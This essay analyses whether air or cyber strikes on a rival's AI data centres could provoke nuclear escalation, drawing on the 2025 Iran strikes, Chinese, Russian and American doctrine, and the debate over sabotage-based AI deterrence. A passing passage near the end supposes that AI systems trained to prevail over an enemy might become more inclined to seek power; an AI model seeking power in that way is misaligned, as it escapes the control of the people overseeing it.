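Bombers on open airfields are also the easiest nuclear forces to hit, as Zhao found for China. The operation showed that surprise can make up for distance, but it provided no evidence that an attacker could find moving launchers or submarines.

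### Iran's enrichment sites

An attacker may hit its targets and still not know what it has achieved. In June 2025, Israel and the United States tried to destroy Iran's ability to enrich uranium, or raise its share of the isotope that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Israel began its strikes on the 13th. Nine days later, American bombers dropped 14 Massive Ordnance Penetrators, 12 on the underground plant at Fordow and two on Natanz, and a submarine fired more than two dozen Tomahawk missiles at Isfahan.

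American officials disagreed about the result almost at once. President Trump declared the sites "obliterated". A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at only a few months, while the CIA director said Iran would need years to rebuild its key facilities. In early July, the Pentagon estimated a setback of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

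Part of this disagreement is about what to measure. A country might restart a few centrifuges within months but need years to rebuild a large plant, so "months" and "years" could both accurately describe the same damage. After a strike on data centres, officials could similarly disagree about whether the setback ended when the rival resumed some training, recovered its old capacity, or built the system the attacker feared. A government that wanted to end a war would be tempted to choose the most favourable measure.

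The uranium itself was a bigger problem. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms enriched to 60% when the attacks began, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Its metal cylinders are small enough to move by truck, and once the bombing started, inspectors could no longer verify where they were. Grossi later said he thought most of the uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan. CNN reported that General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, had told senators that the United States didn't use its largest bombs there because the tunnels were too deep.

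The uncertainty continued into 2026, when the IAEA said it was "increasingly concerned" about an underground enrichment plant at Isfahan that no inspector had visited since the attacks of June 2025, according to The New Arab's *US says thwarted Iranian drone attack on Bahrain*. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, less than nine months after an operation that American officials had described as decisive. They cited Iran's nuclear programme among their reasons.

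The attackers knew an unusual amount about Iran's nuclear programme. International inspectors had measured its uranium for years and visited the main sites shortly before the war, and Israeli intelligence had penetrated the programme deeply. No inspectors count the chips in Chinese or American data centres, and a trained model is much easier to move than 441 kilograms of uranium. An attacker should expect to know less about an AI project after bombing it than the United States knew about Iran's nuclear programme.

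Enriched uranium remains useful for decades, while chips soon become outdated. A hidden stock of chips too small to matter in the first year after a strike would matter even less in the third. A government that struck an AI project might therefore be able to accept some uncertainty about what survived, provided it had also stopped the supply of new chips.

### What restraint in these wars can and cannot tell an attacker

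In the Gulf, in Bryansk and in Iran, the attacker struck the same target or programme more than once. Most proposals for sabotaging AI projects are for a limited attack that ends once it has stopped a dangerous project. If a typical strike leaves enough intact to justify another, the attacker should plan for a campaign and expect the victim to see it as one. The model of strikes on compute involved several dozen targets even without repeated attacks. If each strike had an independent 1% chance of leading to nuclear use, 40 strikes would together have a 33% chance of doing so.

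No one knows how likely such an attack is to provoke nuclear use, and counting past attacks tells us little. Ukraine has struck Russian chip plants and bomber bases at least ten times without a nuclear response. If we treat these as ten independent tests, then even with a 26% risk of nuclear use each time, there would have been about a 5% chance that none led to it. Hardly anyone thinks the risk was that high, but that is because these attacks threatened Russia with so little. An attack on its central AI project together with its nuclear forces would threaten it with much more.

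The cases are also a biased sample, because governments avoid attacks they expect to end in nuclear war. Ukraine attacked bombers that were bombing it, at bases where its drones could do limited damage. Iran chose data centres in small neighbouring countries. The United States and Israel bombed a nuclear programme that hadn't yet produced a weapon. Nobody has tested how a nuclear-armed state would respond to a disarming attack, perhaps partly because potential attackers have thought such an attack too dangerous.

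Iran's behaviour shows how much a state's response can depend on what an attack seems intended to achieve. In June 2025, it fired missiles at Israel throughout a 12-day war, but answered the American bombing with a single missile attack on a US base in Qatar, after giving warning. A ceasefire followed within a day. Eight months later, in 2026, the United States and Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, and Iran attacked ports, energy facilities and data centres across the Gulf. The attackers' aims may not fully explain the difference, because other things had changed between the two wars, including that Iran had already been attacked once. Still, anyone who had relied on Iran's restraint towards the United States in 2025 to predict its response in 2026 would have been badly wrong.

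## How a nuclear-armed state might answer

If a government bombs only its rival's data centres, the rival keeps its nuclear weapons and can still threaten to use them. If the attacker also strikes the nuclear weapons, it gives the rival a reason to fire the ones that survive. More accurate missiles do little to solve this, because the rival's response depends partly on what it thinks the attacker is trying to do.

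Some invented numbers illustrate the dilemma. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, and there is a 1% chance that it would fire all of them after losing its training clusters. The attacker should then expect 3 warheads on average. If the attacker also destroys 95% of the arsenal, but this raises the chance that the rival will fire the rest to 30%, the average rises to 4.5, so attacking the arsenal makes the attacker's position worse. Destroying 99% would lower the average to 0.9, but the attacker would still be 30 times as likely to suffer a nuclear attack of some size as if it had struck only the clusters.

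In this example, counterforce lowers the average only if less than a thirtieth of the arsenal survives. If the attacker instead put the chance of retaliation for striking only the data centres at 10%, counterforce would lower the average once it destroyed more than two-thirds of the warheads. A government that believes its rival's nuclear threats therefore has more reason to attack the arsenal than one that thinks the rival is bluffing. Convincing threats may encourage an attack on a state with vulnerable forces instead of deterring one.

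### Choosing to retaliate and fearing to wait

In *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare*, Bruce Sugden (2021) distinguishes deliberate escalation from accidents and from "inadvertent" escalation. In the inadvertent case, conventional attacks with conventional aims happen to damage the victim's nuclear forces, and the victim responds with nuclear weapons. Sugden expects real cases to mix intention with chance.

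A state whose nuclear arsenal was intact could choose to retaliate for the loss of a training cluster, but it would not have to hurry. It could first demand an end to the strikes, put its forces on alert, or fire conventional missiles. If it did use nuclear weapons, it might fire one or two at the air bases that launched the attack and hold back the rest to deter a reply, but even that would put its own cities at risk over the loss of a data center.

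Once an attacker starts hitting launchers, the victim faces the pressure to fire that Schelling warned of, which strategists call "use it or lose it". The phrase makes firing sound more attractive than it is, because a state that fires its last missiles loses its means of bargaining and probably its cities. Its leaders would need a further reason to fire, such as destroying the bases and sensors the attacker was using, or shocking the attacker into stopping.

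The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge thinks China might use nuclear weapons in this limited way. *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) considers a conventional war with the United States, most plausibly over Taiwan, and finds that an American campaign would threaten much, but not all, of China's nuclear arsenal. Talmadge puts more weight on what Chinese leaders would infer from the campaign than on the damage itself. They would already have seen that deterrence could fail, and might reasonably fear that the United States was attempting conventional counterforce or preparing a nuclear attack. They might then use a few nuclear weapons for military advantage or bargaining leverage, despite China's promise never to use them first.

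In Talmadge's scenario, Chinese leaders could fear that the United States is trying to disarm China even if it is not. If an attacker combined strikes on data centres with deliberate counterforce, that fear would be correct. Her argument applies more strongly to strikes on the several dozen targets an attacker might have to hit to gain a delay of years than to a strike on a single cluster, which would do far less damage than a campaign over Taiwan.

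### Reasons to expect Chinese restraint

In *Dangerous Confidence?* (2019), Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel expect more restraint from China. They read Chinese-language sources and interviewed Chinese experts, who mostly doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited. If Chinese leaders share that doubt, firing one or two nuclear weapons as a warning would look to them like the start of an unlimited war. Cunningham and Fravel also found that China's operational doctrine covered only retaliation and that China had no tactical nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders could use conventional missiles, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites for leverage instead.

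Cunningham and Fravel do not find this entirely reassuring. Chinese leaders who are confident that a war will stay conventional may not notice when it is becoming nuclear. American officials tend to worry more about accidental escalation but are more confident that a nuclear war could stay limited. If each government acted on its own assumption, a small nuclear exchange could grow quickly.

In *Assessing China-U.S. Inadvertent Nuclear Escalation*, Wu Riqiang, whose work on Chinese deterrence Bowers and Hiim cite, reaches the firmer conclusion that the risk is extremely low. He argues that enough of China's nuclear forces would survive unintended attacks, and that China's leaders would probably keep at least emergency communications with them. China's tight central control also makes it unlikely that a local commander would launch without orders.

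Wu's conclusion depends on the damage being unintended. He does not consider an attacker trying to destroy as many launchers as it can find, so his work gives little reassurance to a government planning such an attack. Cunningham and Fravel's evidence also predates most of China's new silos. The case for expecting Chinese restraint is good if a strike hits compute and leaves the arsenal alone, because China would have time and other ways to respond. In a disarming attack, the case rests mainly on the hope that Chinese leaders would keep a peacetime promise while the attacker was destroying their deterrent.

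### Warnings and shared command systems

Even an attacker that wanted to avoid nuclear forces might hit them by mistake. Nuclear and conventional forces are entangled when they share bases, sensors or communications, so that an attack on one may hit or seem to threaten the other. Kristensen and Korda assess, for example, that about a third of China's DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role. If so, an attacker that destroyed 60 of the launchers at random to protect its ships would destroy about 20 that have a nuclear role.

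James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment is more concerned about command systems. His *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) notes that American early-warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so an enemy firing conventional missiles at American bases would have a reason to attack the satellites to help its missiles get past American defences. Washington might think the enemy was preparing a nuclear attack. Acton also describes a "damage-limitation window", in which a government might fear that it was losing the sensors it needed to limit the damage from a nuclear attack, and feel pressure to act before it lost more.

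Both sides can therefore face this danger. Suppose the United States bombs a Chinese training cluster. China replies with conventional missiles against an American air base and attacks the satellites that would detect them. The United States, which started the fighting, then has to judge whether a nuclear attack is coming.

A government might misread an attack even if it weighed the evidence sensibly. Suppose Chinese leaders initially see a 10% chance that an attack on their data centres is the start of a disarming strike. Then a radar near a missile base fails, which they consider three times as likely in a disarming strike as in a limited one. Their estimate should rise to 25%. If they also lose contact with a missile brigade, and consider that five times as likely in a disarming strike, it should rise to about 63%. Yet each failure could have an innocent explanation. The calculation assumes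 that the two failures are independent, and the estimate should rise less if one power cut caused both.

Leaders' launch plans determine how much time they have to check such signs. The US Defense Department says China is working towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which it would launch after detecting incoming missiles but before they landed. Chinese leaders could see this as compatible with their no-first-use promise, because they would believe they were answering a nuclear attack. But if the missiles were conventional, China would have used nuclear weapons first without meaning to.

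Some American officials think careful targeting can avoid these mistakes. Sugden reports that in 2012 the Air Force's chief of staff spoke of an "art of targeting" that would let the United States strike sensors and command systems inside a nuclear-armed country without provoking a nuclear response. This could work in part, since an attacker might leave alone long-range radars and known nuclear communication links. But it would have to know which systems the nuclear forces relied on, and many of those links are secret. Reaching a data centre deep inside China might also require attacks on air defences that protect missile bases. Chinese commanders would see only which systems had been hit or had stopped responding, so they would not know which ones the Americans meant to spare.

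### Strikes on each other's homelands

A conventional exchange might also escalate to nuclear use as each side answers the other's last attack. The danger depends partly on whether both sides recognise the same limits. Strategists call such a limit a firebreak, after the cleared strips that stop forest fires from spreading. Sugden, following Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, says a state can draw the line by the type of weapon or by its effects. Any use of a nuclear weapon crosses a line drawn by weapon type, but a state that draws the line by effects might use a small nuclear weapon without thinking it had crossed it.

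Drawing the line by effects could also work against a state that bombs AI infrastructure. It might take comfort in having used only conventional missiles, but a victim that judged attacks by their consequences might care more about losing years of progress in a technology it thought essential to its survival.

Sugden sets out how a great power might decide whether to strike another's homeland with conventional weapons. In his scheme, the attacker strikes the homeland if it thinks the opponent would need a lot of provocation to use nuclear weapons, and otherwise confines itself to more distant targets. The attacker's own idea of the firebreak instead affects whether it would use small nuclear weapons. Sugden calls the scheme idealised and says it leaves out many factors.

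This extends the political scientist Glenn Snyder's stability-instability paradox, which holds that if neither side can win a nuclear war, both may feel safer fighting smaller wars. Snyder's followers applied this to fighting outside the superpowers' homelands. Sugden thinks accurate long-range missiles may extend it to the homelands, provided the victim does not see the strikes as an existential threat. That condition may be hard to meet for strikes on AI infrastructure, because attacker and victim may both believe that AI will decide the balance of power.

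Kim and Colby (2023) say in *No Sanctuary* that China's options for attacking the American homeland were once essentially limited to cyberattacks and long-range nuclear weapons. Sugden describes how this could change. Russia already has conventional cruise missiles that submarines or bombers could fire at the continental United States, and in 2021 China was developing a long-range bomber and a submarine that might do the same.

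These weapons could make a nuclear war less likely in one respect. A Chinese government that had lost a training cluster could destroy an American one in return, without having to choose between a cyberattack and a nuclear weapon. American leaders might accept that exchange as even and stop. The exchange would be harder to stop if China chose military targets. Sugden lists some that an enemy would find attractive in a long war, including the only base in the continental United States equipped for B-2 bomber operations and the four shipyards that maintained nuclear-powered warships. The B-2 can carry nuclear or conventional bombs, so if China attacked its base to stop the conventional bombing of data centres, it would also be attacking American nuclear forces.

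It might also be hard to tell what an attack was for. Sugden distinguishes strikes meant to destroy something useful to the enemy from strikes meant to frighten it with the risk of nuclear war, but an attacker might choose the same target for either purpose. He also warns that a firebreak which holds in the first days of a war may weaken if the fighting drags on or one side begins to lose. Bombing new data centres month after month would carry that risk.

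### What the three governments have declared

American policy leaves room for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. The first Trump administration said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that the "extreme circumstances" in which it might use nuclear weapons could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", such as attacks on civilian infrastructure or on nuclear forces and their command systems. The Biden administration dropped those examples from its 2022 review but still wanted nuclear weapons to deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". A president is free to depart from either document.

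An attack on a large American training cluster could fit the 2018 wording fairly easily, but fitting it to the 2022 wording would take more argument. Neither text mentions AI. When critics asked in 2018 whether a cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff denied that the review supported one. But Sugden recounts that he then reserved the right to respond to an attack with "strategic consequence", such as one that killed many people or disrupted nuclear command. A strike on a data centre might kill only a few people, so whether it counted as strategic would probably depend on how much the president thought the country had lost.

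Under the nuclear policy that Vladimir Putin approved in November 2024, Russia may use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that poses a critical threat to its sovereignty or territorial integrity. The 2020 version required a threat to the existence of the state. The current version also covers attacks on important state or military facilities if losing them would disrupt a response by Russia's nuclear forces. A data centre would qualify under that clause only if the nuclear forces depended on it.

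But the Russian text contains another condition that doesn't depend on the target. Russia may consider nuclear use if it has reliable information that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have taken off in large numbers and crossed its border. A big enough raid on AI infrastructure could meet this condition before anything exploded. Russia has not used nuclear weapons in response to large drone attacks or Ukraine's strikes on its bombers, so the policy is a poor guide to what Russia will do, as opposed to what it reserves the right to do.

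China has the most restrictive declared policy. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government repeated its commitment not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances", and reaffirmed no first use in an arms control white paper in November 2025. Taken literally, this rules out a nuclear response to conventional strikes on data centres or even silos.

American analysts doubt that China would keep its no-first-use promise in the second case. Sugden notes that Beijing has not disclosed how it would respond to conventional attacks on its nuclear forces. China's doctrine of "active defence" also allows it to strike once it is sure that an enemy intends to attack, and Sugden finds it unclear how this fits with the promise. In its 2024 report on the Chinese military, the US Defense Department judged that China would probably consider using nuclear weapons if a conventional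 attack threatened the survival of its nuclear forces or their command system, or had strategic effects approaching those of a nuclear strike.

The Pentagon's last category could perhaps include the destruction of most of China's AI infrastructure, but the category is an American inference rather than a Chinese statement. A 2004 textbook for China's missile forces offers some support for it, describing a lower threshold for nuclear threats if an enemy threatens conventional attacks on nuclear facilities, major cities or other strategic targets. However, the textbook passage concerns threats rather than launches and was not written about AI. An attacker could reasonably treat China's promise as evidence that a nuclear response to the loss of a few data centres is unlikely, but relying on that promise while attacking Chinese silos would be reckless.

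### How much each side thinks it could lose

How far a government would go depends on what it thinks is at stake, so it can't be determined from declared policy. Sugden gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found that American officials knowingly accepted some risk of nuclear war during the crisis, even though, on most accounts, the missiles in Cuba would not have taken away the American deterrent. A government that expected a rival's AI to expose its submarines and mobile launchers might accept a greater risk.

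The risk of nuclear war could be much higher if both sides feel this way. Suppose each round of strikes carries a 5% risk of nuclear war. If both governments value a data centre at 1% of what they would lose in a nuclear war, neither should accept even one round. If both think losing the AI race would be half as bad as nuclear war, each may accept round after round in the hope that the other will give way. After ten rounds, the total risk would be about 40%.

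Psychology may add to the danger. Sugden cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people tend to take larger gambles to avoid losses than to make gains. The attacker could believe it is about to lose its security, and the victim has already lost its cluster. Most of these experiments concern individuals and modest stakes, so they are weak evidence about governments facing nuclear war. Leaders may become more cautious when they could lose their own capital city.

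An attacker would also find it hard to convince the victim that little was at stake. To justify bombing a nuclear power, it would have to tell its own public and allies that the rival's AI threatened their survival. The victim would hear the same argument and could conclude that it had lost something just as important. The attacker could not easily play down the data centre's importance without weakening its case for war.

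Losing a future deterrent is still very different from losing a present one. A state whose training cluster has been destroyed may fear that it will be defenceless in five years, but it can still retaliate now, and it has time to rebuild, steal a rival's model or harden its nuclear forces. A state whose launchers are under attack does not have that time. Belief in the importance of AI therefore makes nuclear threats over data centres more credible, but counterforce strikes would create much more urgent pressure to carry out a nuclear threat.

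The belief itself may be wrong. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically become dominant by being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level on a wide variety of tasks. A government would still have to turn the technology into wealth or military power at an acceptable cost, and might fail. The report also finds that Beijing is giving AGI higher priority, but that the goal of AGI does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does Silicon Valley. If so, China might see the loss of a training cluster as a grave attack without thinking that it had lost its deterrent. The attacker would then have less reason to fear a nuclear reply, though it would also have less reason to attack.

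Better information about AI could calm both sides or alarm them. In a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make the strategic balance more stable. If it became clear that AGI left nuclear deterrence intact, the powers would have less to fight about. But if AGI proved able to find hidden submarines, a state that had fallen behind would know that it was in danger and had little time.

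### What the CNAS study proposes

*Superpowers and AGI* drew wide attention in September 2026 for its supposed call to bomb Chinese data centres. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of the Indo-Pacific Security Program at CNAS. In *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Wilkins (2026) describes Stokes as calling for readiness drills that extend to military strikes.

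The executive summary is much milder and does not mention bombing. CNAS recommends that officials rehearse when and how Washington might act to keep China from building AGI. It also wants the government to track the inputs to AGI, open diplomatic channels with China, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. The last of these would be hard to combine with air strikes, which could destroy the systems American spies hoped to copy.

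Press accounts do attribute a discussion of force to the report itself. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes a passage in which Stokes calls kinetic attacks the final and most dangerous option, with "the most escalation risk". He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, which he thinks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". Hendrycks and colleagues also prefer cyberattacks to missiles.

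Some of the other quotations seem to come from a talk. Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* reports that Stokes spoke about the study the following week and described working backwards "from the science to the policy implications". His widely quoted comment that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations with China appears to come from the same talk. Stokes wants officials to work out in advance what a decision to bomb would involve, which could just as easily persuade them not to do it. Neither the comment nor the executive summary recommends bombing.

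Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, nonetheless treats the study as advocacy. It calls talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and notes CNAS's close ties to the US government. On retaliation, it says only that both countries are nuclear powers and that the meaning of such a strike "needs no elaboration". The article is opinion, not official Chinese policy, and it stops short of a nuclear threat. But it shows how an American exercise on whether to intervene could look from Beijing. If Chinese planners take the exercise for preparation to attack, they have a reason to disperse their launchers and hide their training clusters before any crisis.

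## Threatening a rival's AI projects without disarming it

A government could threaten its rival's AI projects without threatening its nuclear weapons. It would not need to find submarines or mobile launchers, and the rival would have less reason to fear losing its missiles before it could fire them. But the rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the threat would work only if the rival believed it and chose to give way. This would make the ability to strike compute a means of coercion in Schelling's sense.

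### What the threat needs

Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes deterrence, in Schelling's classic account, as a mix of credible threats and assurances that keeps an adversary from acting. It distinguishes this from compellence, which uses threats to make an adversary stop or reverse something it is already doing. Strategists usually think compellence is harder because the adversary has to back down visibly. Demanding that a rival not start fully automated AI research would be deterrence, but it would become compellence if the rival already had a cluster doing that research and had to shut it down.

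Assurance is easy to neglect. If the United States halts a project at China's demand but China keeps training its own models, the United States has given up its lead for nothing. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, thinks China would probably accept limits on itself, since a state frightened enough to attack would also be frightened enough to slow down. He is less hopeful about American promises not to use superintelligence against China, because little could hold the United States to them once it had an overwhelming advantage. He mentions the option of building AI models that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, though Washington may not want to accept that constraint.

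David Abecassis's essay for MIRI lists seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing it, the threatener must be able to see when the rival crosses it, and both must understand where it is. The rival must also believe that the threatener can carry out its threat and is willing to do so. The threatened harm has to outweigh what the rival would gain, and the rival has to actually weigh the two when it decides. Abecassis thinks MAIM is weakest on the three red-line conditions.

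### Sabotage as self-defence

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if only one state had superhuman AI scientists, its rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would threaten its AI projects whether or not anyone had endorsed MAIM.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these critics mistake self-defence for aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally, and that sabotage can be a proportionate way to preserve a balance of power.

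The reply is reasonable about motives, but a threat can be both defensive and coercive. Self-defence is also easiest to claim when an attack is imminent, and an AI project might be years from threatening anyone, if it ever does. Each government could make the same claim about the other's projects. Calling sabotage self-defence therefore does not help either government decide which project justifies an attack, and it might make both more willing to strike.

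Critics also point out that most people regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic reality, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The Iranian case shows that a state may use force to stop a technology it fears, but Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

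### Where the red line would be

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear attack. A developer could advance by "salami slicing", taking steps too small to justify a war. For example, AI systems could go from doing half of a company's research to doing 95% of it in nine steps of five percentage points, none of which would look very different from the one before.

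Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as the line. They add that vague lines can still deter. American generals have suggested, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no one has taken down the American power grid. Delaney offers a similar example. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it were sure that no NATO country would shoot.

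These examples show that a threat can have some effect without being precise. But a state gives up little in peacetime by leaving a power grid alone, whereas it might give up a great deal by holding back its AI companies, which are already automating parts of their research. The more a rival has to give up, the more it will want to know exactly how much restraint is required.

Abecassis objects that autonomous research is about the latest possible point to react. Developers can improve a model in unforeseen ways after training, so even an inspector might miss the moment it became dangerous. He would draw the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. An attacker could more easily see a rival cross that line, and early strikes on chip supply cause the longest modelled delays. However, an early line would also restrict AI that threatens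 nobody.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that earlier lines might become necessary and expect inspections to help enforce them. Abecassis finds this circular. A state that needs inspections to see whether a rival has crossed a line cannot obtain them by threatening to punish a crossing it can't see. It could threaten to attack something else unless the rival admitted inspectors, but states have good reason to resist such blackmail. The circularity would disappear if both governments wanted inspections for their own protection, but then the threat of sabotage would be less necessary.

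### Denial and punishment

A state that threatens denial warns a rival that its project will fail, while one that threatens punishment warns that going ahead will bring the rival more harm than the project is worth, even if the project succeeds. Sabotage aimed only at training clusters is denial, and MAIM's last resort, attacks on targets unrelated to AI, is punishment.

The RAND critics object that a threat of denial gives a state little reason to give in. Giving in means losing its AI project, and defying the threat leads, at worst, to roughly the same loss, so the state may as well carry on and hope the attack fails.

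Deterrence by denial is demanding, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a rival values a finished project at 100 and has to spend 10 to complete it. If it expects sabotage to stop the project 80% of the time, its expected gain of 20 still exceeds the 10 it has to spend, so it should continue. The threatening state must raise the chance of stopping the project above 90%. If the rival values success at 1,000 because it thinks its survival is at stake, that threshold rises to 99%. If the threatening state could stop the project only half the time, it would have to add a punishment that the rival counts as a loss of more than 40 in the first case, or 490 in the second.

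Estimates of how long it would take to replace destroyed compute suggest that even several dozen successful strikes would usually delay a project by one to five years, whereas denial requires making it fail. Abecassis reaches a similar conclusion from thinner evidence. He estimates that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, which he concedes are a small sample, sabotage slowed both countries' AI projects but never halted them.

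A delay could still matter in a close race. Pimpale puts the American lead over China at about seven months. If China delayed the United States by a year and suffered nothing in return, it would go from seven months behind to five months ahead. If American retaliation also delayed China by a year, China would still be seven months behind, and both countries would have fought a war. Denial by delay therefore works better for a state that can protect its own compute, which would be harder for China than for the United States.

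Evidence about delaying a rival's AI projects is almost no guide to whether threats of punishment would work. That depends on what else the rival values and whether it believes the threatener would attack it. A punishment large enough to outweigh the hope of world dominance would have to be terrible, and a nuclear-armed rival could retaliate in kind. Abecassis notes that strategists often consider denial more stable than punishment, but only if the threatener can carry it out. If sabotage only delays the rival's projects, a threatener that wants more leverage has to move towards threatening punishment, which is more dangerous.

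Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Threats tied to autonomous research might push a developer towards safer methods, and protecting a project from attack would take money away from research. A rival that insisted on hardening its sites after repeated warnings would also reveal its intentions, so others could consider "sober next steps". This argument is more modest and more believable than the claim that no state will dare to race. But "sober next steps" is vague, and against a project that had survived sabotage, those steps would presumably involve broader attacks.

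### Whether anyone would believe it

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats the RAND group's doubts about capability, saying that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The modelled campaigns involved several dozen targets, so a state may not need to hit hundreds to delay a rival. Stopping a well-funded rival seems likely to take closer to that number, since the rival could pool chips from many smaller sites. Mazarr also warns that a state could block an attack if it reached superintelligence first, which gives each side a reason to hurry.

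It is just as doubtful that a state would be willing to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Wildeford and Delaney argue that the victim could deter the sabotage. China might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney adds that Washington apparently could not be sure that a Chinese long-range missile fired at the American mainland was non-nuclear. Unless China used bombers or submarines instead, a threat to bomb American data centres would therefore be hard to distinguish from a threat to start a nuclear war.

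Hendrycks and Khoja think comparisons with nuclear deterrence are misplaced because MAIM depends on neither retaliation nor attribution. A state sabotages a project before it becomes dangerous, and a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out. Sabotage can do damage without either, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want early acts of sabotage to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A developer that doesn't know who corrupted its training run or why can't tell what it is supposed to stop doing. Open attacks give a clearer warning but are also more likely to bring retaliation.

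Delaney, unusually, gives numerical estimates for the argument. He assumes that the United States leads, and estimates how likely each of three premises is if the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability | Some of his reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | About 70% | China may not foresee this, and nuclear deterrence may survive |
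| China then acts, delaying American AI by at least six months | About 60% | China may fear escalation or expect to catch up by stealing models |
| The United States backs down rather than risk world war | About 60% | Washington may think China is bluffing, or move training to protected sites |

Multiplying the probabilities of the three premises gives about 25%, which Delaney calls the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. But his second premise already includes a six-month delay, so by his own definitions the first two premises are enough, and their product is 42%. The 25% is better read as the chance that China acts and the United States then gives in.

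Neither figure is precise. If each of the three probabilities were ten points higher, their product would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15%. Delaney also says that China is less likely to act if it expects a fierce American response, so the second and third premises are linked. His estimates cover every form of sabotage, including cyberattacks, and he gives no separate estimate for missiles. If his estimates are right, MAIM is still more likely than not to fail to restrain the leader, but an attempt could also be quite likely.

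### When only missiles are left

*Against racing to AGI* warns that as AI projects become more secure, a state that wants to threaten one could be left with only missiles. This could happen if AI systems learn to find and fix flaws in the software around them, and guards and surveillance keep saboteurs out. The state might then fire at a data centre it wrongly believed was training the decisive system. Deterrence also requires the important decision-makers on both sides to believe that the other will attack, and some of them may not know about the threat.

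Hendrycks and Khoja propose discouraging states from hardening AI projects, so that the projects remain vulnerable to milder sabotage. That would preserve the alternatives to missiles, but criminals and other governments could also use the openings left for a rival. Those openings might also let in terrorists, whom Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep away from dangerous AI.

*Against racing to AGI* does not reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war, and the paper does not decide which risk is greater. A delay might give researchers time to make AI safer. It might also encourage governments to train AI systems to prevail over an enemy, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. However, governments would train AI to favour themselves in any case. The objection that sabotage cannot stop progress permanently is weaker, since Hendrycks and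 Khoja hope only to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can verify a better arrangement.

### What the defender can do

Two of the three RAND critics have since proposed alternatives. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and wants the United States to hide, disperse, harden and defend its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller 2026) also recommends a more resilient AI industry, along with ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons. Its strategy is not meant to win the AI race or slow it down.

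Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Neither superpower could gain from striking first because both could retaliate afterwards, so he wants AI projects that an attacker could not disable. One weakness in this comparison is that a training cluster that can survive an attack might be producing the system that makes the other side's missiles useless, whereas a survivable missile reassures both sides if its owner has no need to fire early.

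Mazarr answers that superintelligence will arrive through many uneven steps, without one moment when a state gains a monopoly. If he is right, a rival has little to fear from a protected cluster. But if AI research instead accelerates suddenly, the same protection could convince the rival that it has to act before it can no longer stop the project. The case for resilience therefore depends heavily on which of the two scenarios governments expect.

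Striking a data centre far from cities and military bases is likely to kill fewer people, which lowers the risk of escalation but also makes a strike more tempting. Delaney therefore recommends remote sites to people who want sabotage to remain possible. He thinks those who would rather the United States pressed ahead should harden data centres and prepare to spread training over several sites.

Dispersal forces an attacker to hit more targets, so a small strike becomes less attractive. It also makes the project harder to watch. A government that spread its chips among 20 sites could truthfully say it was protecting its economy, but a rival could still suspect it of preparing to train AI in secret.

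Burying a data centre is more provocative. By Hendrycks and colleagues' estimate, a buried site would take six to ten years to build if an ordinary one takes two, and a rival could watch the digging and decide to attack before it was finished. A commenter defending MAIM beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article suggests threatening such an attack. A finished bunker might discourage an attack, but the site would invite one during the years of construction.

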